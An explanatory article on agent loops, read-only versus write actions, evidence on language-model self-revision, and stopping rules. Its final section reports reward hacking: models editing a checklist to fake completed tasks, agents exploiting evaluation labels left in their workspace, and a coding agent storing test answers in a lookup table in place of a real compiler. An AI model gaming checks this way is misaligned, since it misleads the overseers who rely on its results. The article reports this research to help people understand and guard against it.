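# Agent loops and write actions: feeding a language model's output back to it, and letting it change real systems

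## What is an agent loop, and what counts as a write action?

An agent loop is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and adds the results to the model's next input. The coding assistants, research tools and customer-service systems that companies sell as AI agents run loops of this kind. Some actions only gather information, such as searching the web or reading a file. Others change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money between accounts. Engineers call these write actions, by analogy with databases, where programs read or write records.

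Write actions have quickly become common. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools by what they let an agent do. Tools that directly modify something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads count installations, not calls, and nine in ten were of software-related tools, so the figures probably reflect what programmers were trying out better than what businesses ran from day to day.

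### From a single call to a loop

In a single model call, a program sends text and the model replies with text. Language models are stateless, meaning they keep no record of previous calls, so for a second call to build on the first, the program has to send all the relevant material again (Valente, 2026, *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*).

In a single call, a model can suggest what might be wrong with a piece of software, but it cannot run the software to find out. To make this possible, a developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes. The model can then reply with a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to run a function. The model affects the world only when another program acts on its text in this way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding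 agent, in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model outputs a call to the `shell` tool with the command `cat README.md` (which displays the file), the folder to run it in, and an identifier. Codex runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's next input under the same identifier.

In pseudocode, the whole cycle looks like this:

```
history = [task]
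for step in 1..MAX_STEPS:
    input  = instructions + tool_list + history   # build the input
    output = model(input)                         # call the model
    history.append(output)
    call = parse_tool_call(output)                # look for a tool call
    if call is None:                              # test for stopping
        return output
    result = run(call)                            # carry out the action
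    history.append(result)                        # append the result
return "step limit reached"
```

If the output contains no tool call, the program treats it as the final answer and stops. The step limit ends runs in which the model would otherwise keep calling tools.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, from the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, follows a short run through this cycle. The request is to fix the failing tests for one file. The model first runs the tests, and three fail. On the second turn it reads the file and its tests. On the third it edits the file and runs the tests again, and they pass. Its fourth output announces the fix and contains no tool call, so the loop ends. A cap of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit. Anthropic's software doesn't limit turns or spending unless the developer sets a cap.

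The history grows at every step, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. According to Bolin, when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the program replaces the history with a shorter version. Late in a long run, the model may therefore be choosing its next action based on a condensed version of what it did earlier.

A developer can put a check between parsing a call and running it. In Anthropic's version, a blocked call produces a rejection message instead of a result. The message goes into the history like any other, and the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

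None of this takes much code. Valente wrote a small coding agent called Ark for teaching and research, and its loop is 18 lines long. Using a commercial model, Ark solved 8 of the 10 tasks in a benchmark that Valente built alongside it. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents, nearly all for programming, and found an agent loop at the centre of every one. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines and a single command-line tool. Its reported benchmark scores are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the developers measured these themselves, with different models and on different dates. Much of the extra code in the larger systems handles permissions, recovery from failure and cost control.

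Developers also run this loop inside other loops. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a goal-based version, in which a second model checks a stated condition each time the first tries to stop, and sends it back to work until the condition is met or the turns run out. A time-based version restarts the agent at a set interval, such as every five minutes, to deal with new comments on a piece of code. Other loops start on a schedule or in response to an event, with no person present. All of these use the same inner cycle, but they differ in what starts the work and what determines when it is finished.

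### What goes back to the model

The program can append any text it likes to the history, and it matters a good deal where that text came from.

Sometimes the output fed back to the model is a draft. The model writes a reply to a customer, the program returns it to the model with a request to find faults, and the model rewrites it. No new information has come from outside the loop, and nobody knows whether the second version is better than the first until somebody checks.

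Sometimes the output fed back to the model is a plan. Chip Huyen, who writes about machine-learning engineering, gave an example in a July 2024 post on how companies build AI applications: planning a weekend in Paris. The model first lists activities, including a visit to the Eiffel Tower. The program feeds each activity back, and the model breaks it into smaller tasks, such as checking the opening hours, buying tickets and finding a restaurant nearby. Feeding back the plan produces a list of tasks, but it doesn't give the model any new information about the opening hours.

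The third possibility is the observed result of an action. In Anthropic's example, the three failing tests came from running the code, and the model could only have guessed at them without doing so. An observation can provide independent evidence that the model is wrong, which the model's own drafts and plans can't.

Mixing reasoning with actions and observations goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model's context at step t is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), a list of observations o and actions a in order. *ReAct* adds thoughts, which are passages of free text, to the available actions. A thought doesn't change the environment, so no observation follows it and the context becomes cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought). For question answering, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer. None of these actions could alter an article.

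Yao and colleagues then hand-labelled a sample of wrong answers from two set-ups. When the model only reasoned, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures. When it could also consult Wikipedia, they accounted for none of the failures, but other reasoning errors rose from 16% to 47%, including runs where the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. It is less clear why ReAct succeeds, since *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) credits its results on planning tasks to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems.

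Despite that dispute, coding agents in 2026 still typically follow the ReAct cycle, according to Valente, and Barbaste and colleagues describe it as the basis of most current designs. However, Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared thirteen open-source coding agents and found that most combine several patterns, such as planning before execution or a cycle of generating, testing and repairing code. The history of a single run can therefore contain drafts, plans and observations.

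### Read-only and write actions

In the same 2024 post, Huyen distinguished read-only actions, which retrieve information from a source without changing it, from actions that change the source or the world. Her 2025 book *AI Engineering* keeps the distinction and connects it to an old definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Willison's *Agents*, a short note on the book's chapter, describes the pair as sensors and actuators.

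The book's examples show that one tool can both read and write. A tool that runs SQL, the standard language for database commands, can retrieve, change, or delete a table. An email tool can read messages and reply to them. A banking tool can return a balance or start a transfer. A developer who connects a database so that the model can look things up may also have let it change or delete data, depending on the connection's permissions.

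Huyen argues that write actions make a system vastly more capable, but that granting them requires trust in both the system's abilities and its security. With read-only tools, an agent can research potential customers and find their contact details. With write actions, it can also send the first emails, follow up on responses and enter orders in the company's database. Huyen argues that just as a company would not give an intern the authority to delete its production database, it should not let an unreliable AI start bank transfers. Security matters because of prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that the model follows as if its user had written it. If the system has write access, the attacker can corrupt data as well as read it. Huyen does not rule out letting AI act, however. She points out that people fail too, and hopes that security will one day be good enough for people to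 trust autonomous systems.

Standards bodies have since adopted the distinction and refined it. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), a report by the US standards agency NIST on a workshop with about 140 experts, puts a "constrained write" category between read-only and write. An agent that works through one application's interface has constrained write access, while one that controls a whole computer has full write access. NIST also separates trusted environments from untrusted ones, so a research agent that reads the open internet is classified differently from an agent that reads a company's own documents, even though neither can change anything.

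The Model Context Protocol (2026), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools, has four optional fields in which a tool's supplier can state whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive or only add something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. Each blank field defaults to the worst case. Anthropic's software uses the first field to schedule work. Tools marked read-only may run at the same time, while tools that change things run one after another so that they don't interfere with each other. But the fields are only hints, and the standard doesn't stop a tool marked read-only from deleting files.

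### Hard cases

Some actions are hard to classify. Stein automatically sorted tools into perception, reasoning and action. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the sorting 81% of the time. Huyen defines a write action as one that changes the source's state. A slightly broader question works better for the hard cases: what is different for anyone or anything outside the run once it is over?

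An agent might fetch a web page using an address that ends in a customer's card number. This is a GET request. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official register of web request types, lists GET as safe and DELETE as unsafe, where "safe" means that the sender asks only to retrieve something. But whoever runs the server can find the card number in its logs, so the agent has in effect sent a message, and the request should count as a write action despite its type. The same tool fetching a weather forecast would be read-only, so a label on the tool can't settle whether a particular request is a write action. The Model Context Protocol maintainers make a related point about a tool that searches email, whose risk depends on what else the agent can do in the same session.

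Saving an email draft without sending it is one of the mildest write actions. It adds a record to a mailbox, and normally nobody outside the company sees it. A member of staff who reads the draft and sends it makes the decision to send, but if the mail system automatically sends every saved draft at five o'clock, the agent has in effect sent a delayed email by saving one.

Whether code that runs in an isolated copy of a system counts as a write action depends on which system you are considering. Software teams distinguish production, the live systems and data that real users depend on, from staging, a copy in which they try out changes. NIST lists a sandboxed code interpreter (one that is cut off from the rest of the machine) among its action tools, in the same group as phone calls and robotic arms, and the code does write to files inside the sandbox. But if the isolation was real and the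 team then throws the copy away, production is unchanged, so the action was read-only with respect to production. A copy that holds a live password and has an open network connection is not isolated, even if it is called a sandbox. Bolin mentions a similar trap in Codex, where the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

The oddest case is a note that an agent writes to its own memory, which is a write action if it outlasts the run and affects a later decision. NIST classifies memory under reasoning, with calculators and scratchpads, and this seems right for notes that are lost when a run ends. Ark's memory works that way, and each run starts empty. Codex can keep a memory from one session to the next, as Barbaste and colleagues found in its source code. Suppose an agent stores the sentence "customers in this region always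 qualify for a refund" on a Monday. The following week, that sentence is part of the input to a run about a different customer, and the people responsible may not know it is there. The agent changed only one file on Monday, but that file affected a decision a week later.

### A support agent

A single invented example will serve to keep these distinctions concrete. A company that sells kitchenware runs an agent on its support desk, with four tools:

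| Tool | What it does | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Returns the customer's message and earlier correspondence | Read-only |
| `look_up_order` | Returns the items, the price and the delivery status | Read-only |
| `save_draft` | Stores a reply for a member of staff to check and send | Write, visible to staff only |
| `issue_refund` | Returns money to the customer's card | Write, moves money |

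A customer writes that a $38 teapot arrived in pieces. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the order and finds that the teapot came two days ago. It then outputs `issue_refund(order=5521, amount=38)`, and the program runs the call and adds the payment system's confirmation to the history. Next the agent saves a draft apology. Its last output contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

All four calls went through the same line of the pseudocode, `result = run(call)`, so the loop treats the refund the same way as the lookup unless the developer adds a check. Huyen notes that some systems guarantee that a model can name only functions that exist, but they cannot guarantee that it fills in the correct values. A call with `amount=380` is as well formed as one with `amount=38`. The history also contains the customer's message, which is text from a stranger, alongside results from the company's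 own systems.

The company would presumably try all this in staging first, with made-up tickets and a payment system in test mode. The model can produce the same refund call there without moving any money, whereas in production the call takes $38 out of the company's account.

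## When does feeding a model its own output improve the result?

Asking a model to revise its own draft takes one more call and no new tools. Whether the second draft is better depends on how often the revision fixes a mistake and how often it introduces one. Researchers have measured both since 2023. Revision has helped most reliably when the program also gave the model outside information, such as the output of a failed test, or when the answer was easy to check.

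### The methods of 2023 and the first objections

In Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a draft, critiques it, and revises it using the critique, with no extra training. The program repeats the last two steps. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) treats these two steps as functions. A critic takes the task and the answer and returns feedback, and a refiner takes the task, the answer and the feedback and returns a new answer. In Self-Refine, the critic and the refiner are the same model with different prompts. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Self-Refine gained 20% on average across its tasks but improved only modestly on mathematics.

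In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published the same year, a model attempts a task several times. After each attempt, the model evaluates how it went and writes a reflection in plain language, which the program includes in the next attempt. A coding agent might write that its function failed on an empty list and should check the length first. Shinn and colleagues designed the method to draw on external tools, which later proved very important.

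Huang and colleagues objected later that year, finding that models often fail to improve their reasoning without a hint about what is wrong. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), some of the reported gains had depended on access to the correct answers. A program that has the correct answer can stop the loop as soon as the model reaches it, which prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. But someone who already had the answer would not need the loop. Huang and colleagues also compared revision with asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer, which could do better for the same number of model calls.

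*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, found no work showing that a model could correct itself on general tasks using feedback it was prompted to give on its own output. Correction worked when the model had reliable external feedback or had been trained at large scale to correct itself. It also worked on some tasks unusually suited to it, such as those whose answers can be split into separate parts.

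### A formula for repeated revision

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, reduced the question to two probabilities. The confidence level, CL, is the probability that a right answer is still right after a round of revision. The critique score, CS, is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. The right answers after round t are the ones that survived the round plus the ones that the round repaired:

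Accₜ = CL · Accₜ₋₁ + CS · (1 − Accₜ₋₁)

Writing α for CL − CS, this becomes:

Accₜ = α · Accₜ₋₁ + CS

Accuracy stops changing at the value Upp for which Upp = α · Upp + CS. Solving for Upp gives CS/(1 − α), or CS/(1 − CL + CS). Subtracting the equation for Upp from the one for Accₜ leaves Accₜ − Upp = α(Accₜ₋₁ − Upp), so every round multiplies the distance from Upp by α. After t rounds, therefore:

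Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀)

In the experiments α lay between 0 and 1, so the distance shrinks with each round.

Suppose CL is 0.9 and CS is 0.3, so α is 0.6 and the limit is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. A model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 keeps 54 of them and corrects 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so its total rises to 66. With the same rates, a model that starts with 80 right answers keeps 72 and corrects 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so its total falls to 78.

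| Accuracy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL 0.9, CS 0.3, low start | 60% | 66% | 69.6% | 71.8% | 75% |
| CL 0.9, CS 0.3, high start | 80% | 78% | 76.8% | 76.1% | 75% |
| CL 1, CS 0.3 (perfect verifier) | 60% | 72% | 80.4% | 86.3% | 100% |

Upp, which Yang and colleagues call an upper bound, is one only if the loop's accuracy starts below it. When they artificially set different starting accuracies, the final accuracy was the same.

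The bottom row shows the effect of a verifier that always recognises a right answer. The program stops revising an answer once the verifier accepts it, so CL is 1 and the formula becomes Accₜ = 1 − (1 − CS)ᵗ(1 − Acc₀). CS is still 0.3, but the model never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and accuracy reaches 93% after five rounds.

A real case of the high start comes from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, who counted the changes in both directions for 29 open-weight models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems correctly at first. Revision repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers and spoiled 31 of the right ones. That is a repair rate of 27% against a damage rate of only 2.5%, and the score still fell by four. Putting these rates into the formula gives a limit of 91.5%, a little under the 92.5% with which the model started.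 (About half of the first attempts ran into a length limit before the model had finished reasoning, so the rates might differ with more room.)

The formula assumes that the model sees only its latest answer in each round, not the whole history, and that CL and CS stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues checked the resulting curves over five rounds on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight datasets, and the curves fitted well. All those tests used unaided revision, in which the program just asked the question again. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates and notes that Liu and Meng (2026) had independently built a similar model of repeated revision.

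Constant rates are the more doubtful assumption, because some wrong answers are easier to repair than others. Suppose 40 answers out of 100 are wrong, and the model has a 60% chance of repairing each of 20 of them but cannot repair the other 20. The average repair rate in the first round is 30%, as in the example above. But the repairable answers soon run out, so even with a perfect verifier, accuracy rises from 60% to only 80%, rather than the 100% that a constant repair rate would eventually give.

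### Revision without outside help

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, November 2025) measures how much of the difficulty lies in finding the mistake. It tests 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including California bar exam questions, Korean university essay prompts, and problems in mathematics and statistics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if another model, GPT-4.1, judges that it meets all of them. Six experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of the criteria and judged 96% of them appropriate.

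Each model had up to five turns, including its first answer. In the unaided version, the program gave no hints and the model decided whether to keep refining. In the guided version, the program listed the criteria that the last answer had failed. For two of the models, Lee and colleagues also report an intermediate version, in which the model received the complete checklist and had to work out what its answer lacked.

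| Answers that pass (%) | First answer | Turn 5, no help | Turn 5, checklist shown | Turn 5, told what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | – | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | – | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | 30.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points by revising its answers unaided and finished with the best unaided score. No model gained more than 2.6 points. Gemini passed 75.8% of the problems once it could see the criteria, so it could usually write a complete answer but had failed to identify what was missing from its own. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting that there is an error, locating it and correcting it. The RefineBench results suggest that the first two are the bottleneck.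 When Lee and colleagues told models about only half of the criteria, the models corrected their answers on those but improved little on the rest.

For the guided scores, GPT-4.1 marked the revisions against the same list used to guide them, so Claude Opus 4.1's 98.4% shows how well it follows a specific list of complaints. A user who could write such a list would already have done much of the work.

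Most models also stopped too early, typically around the third or fourth turn, when more than two thirds of the answers were still failing. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 70% fewer words of reasoning after its first turn, and in one example its output by the third turn described its earlier answer as complete and correct.

Newer models have replaced all of these. Stav and colleagues had several somewhat later ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, revise their answers once without help, and found gains on most tasks. The largest gains were on SAT problems, which require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones. The Gemini 3 preview went from 97% to 100%, but only from 80.9% to 82.3%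 on a set of hard open-ended reasoning questions.

The changes looked different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11% to 13.5% on the multiple-choice part, but the difference was not statistically significant. It abandoned more than three quarters of its original right answers and gained slightly more new right answers than it lost, which looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes.

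Stav and colleagues see the pattern as one of task type. Across the parts of one reasoning benchmark, the gain from revision went up with how easily an answer could be checked (a rank correlation of 0.65), although they relied on two language models to rate that. This seems right to me as far as it goes

, since a model that can check an answer cheaply has something close to a verifier of its own.

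Results are mixed where checking is harder. Zhang found that revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also tested five wordings of the request to revise on the reading questions with 11 models, and all five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral request lowered it the least, while pressing the model to change its answer made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

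Wan and colleagues ran one round of Self-Refine on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 17% to 34%. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85% to 52%, because the model replaced well over a third of its correct answers with wrong ones. Wan and colleagues were promoting their own method and chose tasks because older methods fail on them, so these figures probably show self-review near its worst.

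The best evidence that self-correction helps comes from CorrectBench, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised scores on all six datasets for which the paper reports it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the average rose from 18.6% to 40.7%. That gain is hard to interpret because the starting score is below the 25% or so expected from guessing, as GPQA questions normally offer four options. Part of the improvement may come from models giving a usable answer at the second attempt. Gains on the other five datasets ranged from about 1 to 8 points. Models trained to reason at length gained little, and asking for step-by-step reasoning was often competitive with self-correction and much quicker.

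Models may miss errors partly because of where the text appears in the conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which rarely show anyone correcting themselves halfway through an answer. The effect was much smaller for mistakes the models had made on their own. When shown these mistakes as someone else's, the models caught between 4% and 11% of those they had missed. Presenting a draft as another writer's work may therefore help a little, but it leaves most errors in place.

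### What outside feedback adds

Compiler errors and search results, like the failing tests in Anthropic's example, are independent evidence. A compiler reports an undefined variable however plausible the code looks, and a search result can supply a fact that the model never had.

Suppose the kitchenware company's support agent drafts a reply saying the teapot arrived last month. Rereading the draft gives the model no new information about the date, but a call to `look_up_order` returns the actual delivery date.

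A reliable check raises both rates in the formula. CL rises because the program can stop when the answer passes, and CS rises because an error message narrows down what to change. CorrectBench offers a rough comparison using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A method in which the model asks itself verification questions repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. A method that revises answers using search results repaired 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. If those rates held over many rounds, accuracy would level off at about 84% with self-questioning and 91% with search.

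Reflexion shows the same thing more clearly. When Tie and colleagues ran it without external tools, average accuracy fell by 11 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and by 19 points on school mathematics. With tools, accuracy rose by 7 and 3 points, respectively.

Even when feedback is good, the model still has to act on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, isolated this step by choosing tasks that a simple program can check perfectly, such as writing a passage of an exact length that contains certain phrases. After each draft, the checker listed everything still wrong, including how many words to add or cut, and the model could revise up to eight times. The 19 models tested included several from 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with 99.8% of its texts correct, Claude Opus 5 with 99.0% and Gemini 3.6 Flash with 92.8%, counting first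 drafts that needed no revision. The weakest model got 17.4% correct.

In these results, the strongest models of mid-2026 almost always followed exact feedback on narrow tasks. The results don't show whether the same models would notice what they had left out of a legal essay, which was the hard part of RefineBench.

Size was a poor guide to performance among the smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, averaged 56.0%. When Jiang and colleagues gave different models identical drafts to fix, Llama 3.1 8B still finished between 42 and 77 points ahead of the three others they compared it with, so its lead did not come only from better first drafts. One Qwen model typically left the length unchanged, whether the checker asked it to cut ten words or add twenty.

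Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had separately found a similar limit with feedback in ordinary language (*Feedback Friction*, NeurIPS 2025). They gave a second model the correct answer and, where there was one, the worked solution, and had it explain the solving model's mistake without giving the answer away. The solving model could try up to ten times. Detailed explanations worked much better than only saying that the answer was wrong, and lifted Llama 4 Maverick by 27 points on a mathematics competition. But progress slowed after the first two to four attempts, and on that competition even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short of what the feedback should have allowed. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong.

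The program in that experiment never sent a right answer back for revision, so CL was 1 and accuracy should climb steadily towards 100% under the simple formula. Yang and colleagues did see such a climb when they gave models a perfect verifier. The most likely explanation for the difference is that, as in the example of the 40 wrong answers, the average repair rate falls once the easier mistakes have been fixed. The models tested in *Feedback Friction* date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well level off at a higher accuracy.

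External feedback is only as good as its source. A model can pass a weak test without solving the problem. When feedback comes from acting on a live system, every attempt also has real consequences.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to end the loop when an answer passes a reliable check. Many writing tasks have no such check, but a program can instead end the loop when the text has almost stopped changing. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. They counted an abstract as settled when two revisions in a row each altered less than 2% of the characters and changed the word count by less than 3%. All 50 settled, on average after 2.4 rounds, or 1.4 when the model ran with the least randomness, so most of the later rounds cost money but changed almost nothing.

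A text that has settled can still be wrong. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared versions of ten of the abstracts and preferred the tenth revision every time, for clarity and style. But GPT-5.5 saw only the title and the abstract, so it could not have detected a misreported experiment, and the text would presumably have settled just as quickly with that error in it.

With a numerical score, the program can weigh the likely gain from another round against its price. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, did this for code. Their program ran each version against a test suite, scored it from 0 to 1 for speed and memory use (with 0 for code that failed), and kept the best version so far. Let x be the best score so far, x′ the best score after one more round, β the value of a perfect score and c the price of a round. If improvements get smaller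 as scores rise, as they did in the data, the best policy is to stop at one fixed threshold, which is the same in every round. The threshold follows from asking whether a single further round would pay for itself. The program should continue as long as:

β · (E[x′] − x) > c

Hammar and colleagues estimated E[x′], the expected value of x′, from earlier runs on similar tasks. A round with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent, so if a perfect score is worth $1, another round is worth running only when the expected rise in score is more than 0.01. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while costs rose linearly. On 50 new tasks, the threshold rule balanced quality and cost better than any fixed number of rounds from one to six.

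Keeping the best version prevents a bad revision from replacing a good one, but it requires an outside score, since a program with no check can't tell which version is best. Zhang tried a partial substitute, a small classifier that uses the first answer to predict whether revision is worth the risk. For one Qwen model on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the classifier. For another Qwen model on cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier eliminated the entire gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

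A fixed limit of three or four rounds would suit the abstracts and most of the code, but not every task. In the exact-length tests, several models were still finishing new texts close to the eighth revision. Repetition is a better warning sign for these tasks. *CyberCorrect* (2026) uses the control-engineering term "oscillation" for loops that alternate between answers, and Jiang and colleagues found that 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the task, had reproduced an earlier draft character for character. Among length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, the odds of later success were about 95% lower for a run that had only repeated itself than for one that had never repeated itself.

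Repetition may not cause the failure. Jiang and colleagues took runs that had got stuck, deleted the earlier drafts and feedback from the model's input, and let it continue from the current draft. Llama 3.1 8B then produced something new far more often, but its success rate rose by only 11 percentage points, to 22%. Once a loop starts repeating itself, handing the task to a different model or a person is probably better than trying another revision.

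## What happens when the loop's check is flawed?

A revision loop stops when its check accepts the output, and nearly every practical check accepts some outputs that are wrong. A test suite may cover only part of what a program has to do, and a model that grades essays may give extra points for ornate prose. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a check without doing what the check's designer wanted to measure.

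### Optimisation without training

The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A revision loop changes the model's input instead. Each round adds the last draft, its score and the judge's criticisms to the history, so the next draft tends to contain more of whatever the judge rewards. Some programs also keep only the highest-scoring draft. The score goes up over several rounds, so the loop is a form of optimisation. The score can rise because the work is better or because the model has produced something that the check wrongly rewards.

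Suppose a first attempt has failed the check. Let c be the probability that the next revision is right and passes, and h the probability that it is wrong but passes anyway. The loop stops at the first pass. After t revisions, the proportion of tasks that have passed is 1 − (1 − c − h)ᵗ, and a fraction h/(c + h) of those passes are false. The earlier accuracy formula assumed a perfect verifier, for which h = 0. The table below keeps h at 0.03 and varies c, which is lower for harder tasks.

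| Out of 100 failed tasks | Right after 5 rounds | False passes after 5 rounds | Right in the end | False passes in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manageable (c = 0.30) | 79 | 8 | 91 | 9 |
| Hard (c = 0.03) | 13 | 13 | 50 | 50 |
| Impossible (c = 0) | 0 | 14 | 0 | 100 |

If the loop runs for long enough, everything passes in all three rows, so the pass rate can't be used to tell them apart. In practice, c falls once the easier mistakes are gone, so a pass in round eight is more suspect than a pass in round one unless h falls as well.

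McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested models on tasks like those in the bottom row in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. In one task, an agent could earn a high score only by editing a checklist to make it look as if it had finished research tasks that it hadn't. The small model GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. It did so in 2% of runs when the program showed it the score and had it reflect before trying again, with the earlier attempts still in its input. Other models did so in up to 97% of runs. Because no honest answer could score well, these percentages are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary work, but they show that a loop can lead models to a strategy they almost never used in single attempts.

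Pressure from users can also lead an agent to exploit a flawed check. In *Chasing the Public Score*, users repeatedly asked coding agents to raise their score on an evaluation file whose correct labels were in the agents' workspace. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the labels within ten rounds.

### One model as author and judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with human graders. A model revised each of 23 personal essays from college applications five times. The same model acted as author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge scored grammar, depth, detail and style from 1 to 10, gave an overall score, and wrote suggestions for the author. Three people with a background in the humanities also graded each version using the same rubric, and none saw two versions from the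 same run.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both kept rising.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. When author and judge saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly drifted away from the human ones, and they drifted further with three shared rounds than with one. When the two roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one role then had more information than in the one-round version. Another copy of the judge, which saw each essay alone, stayed close to the human graders throughout, so GPT-3.5 could evidently grade these essays about as people did until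 it shared a conversation with the author. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model makes the same misjudgements in both roles when they share a context, so the author drifts towards prose that the judge overrates.

With 23 essays in each condition, a moderate gap could remain without being statistically significant. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human graders liked its later drafts better. No condition used different models as author and judge.

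The results still support the easy precaution of giving the checker the task, the criteria and the finished output, but not the conversation that produced it. This also fits Tsui's finding that models overlook mistakes in their own replies that they would catch in a user's message. In the kitchenware company's case, a second model would receive the customer's complaint, the order record and the draft reply, but not the agent's justification for the reply. However, a fresh copy of the same model has the same weights and would probably miss many of the same mistakes.

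### When the check is a test suite

Coding agents have a check that looks much firmer than a grade for style, since a test either passes or fails. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much a pass is worth. They wrote 30 programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, each of which covers one feature. Hidden tests then combine the features without adding any requirement. In the database task, for example, the visible tests try joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure is a simple difference:

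gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of the model. The gap grew with program size. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size was only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21).

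In the most striking case, an agent building a C compiler first wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The program managing the search kept the lookup table because it scored higher.

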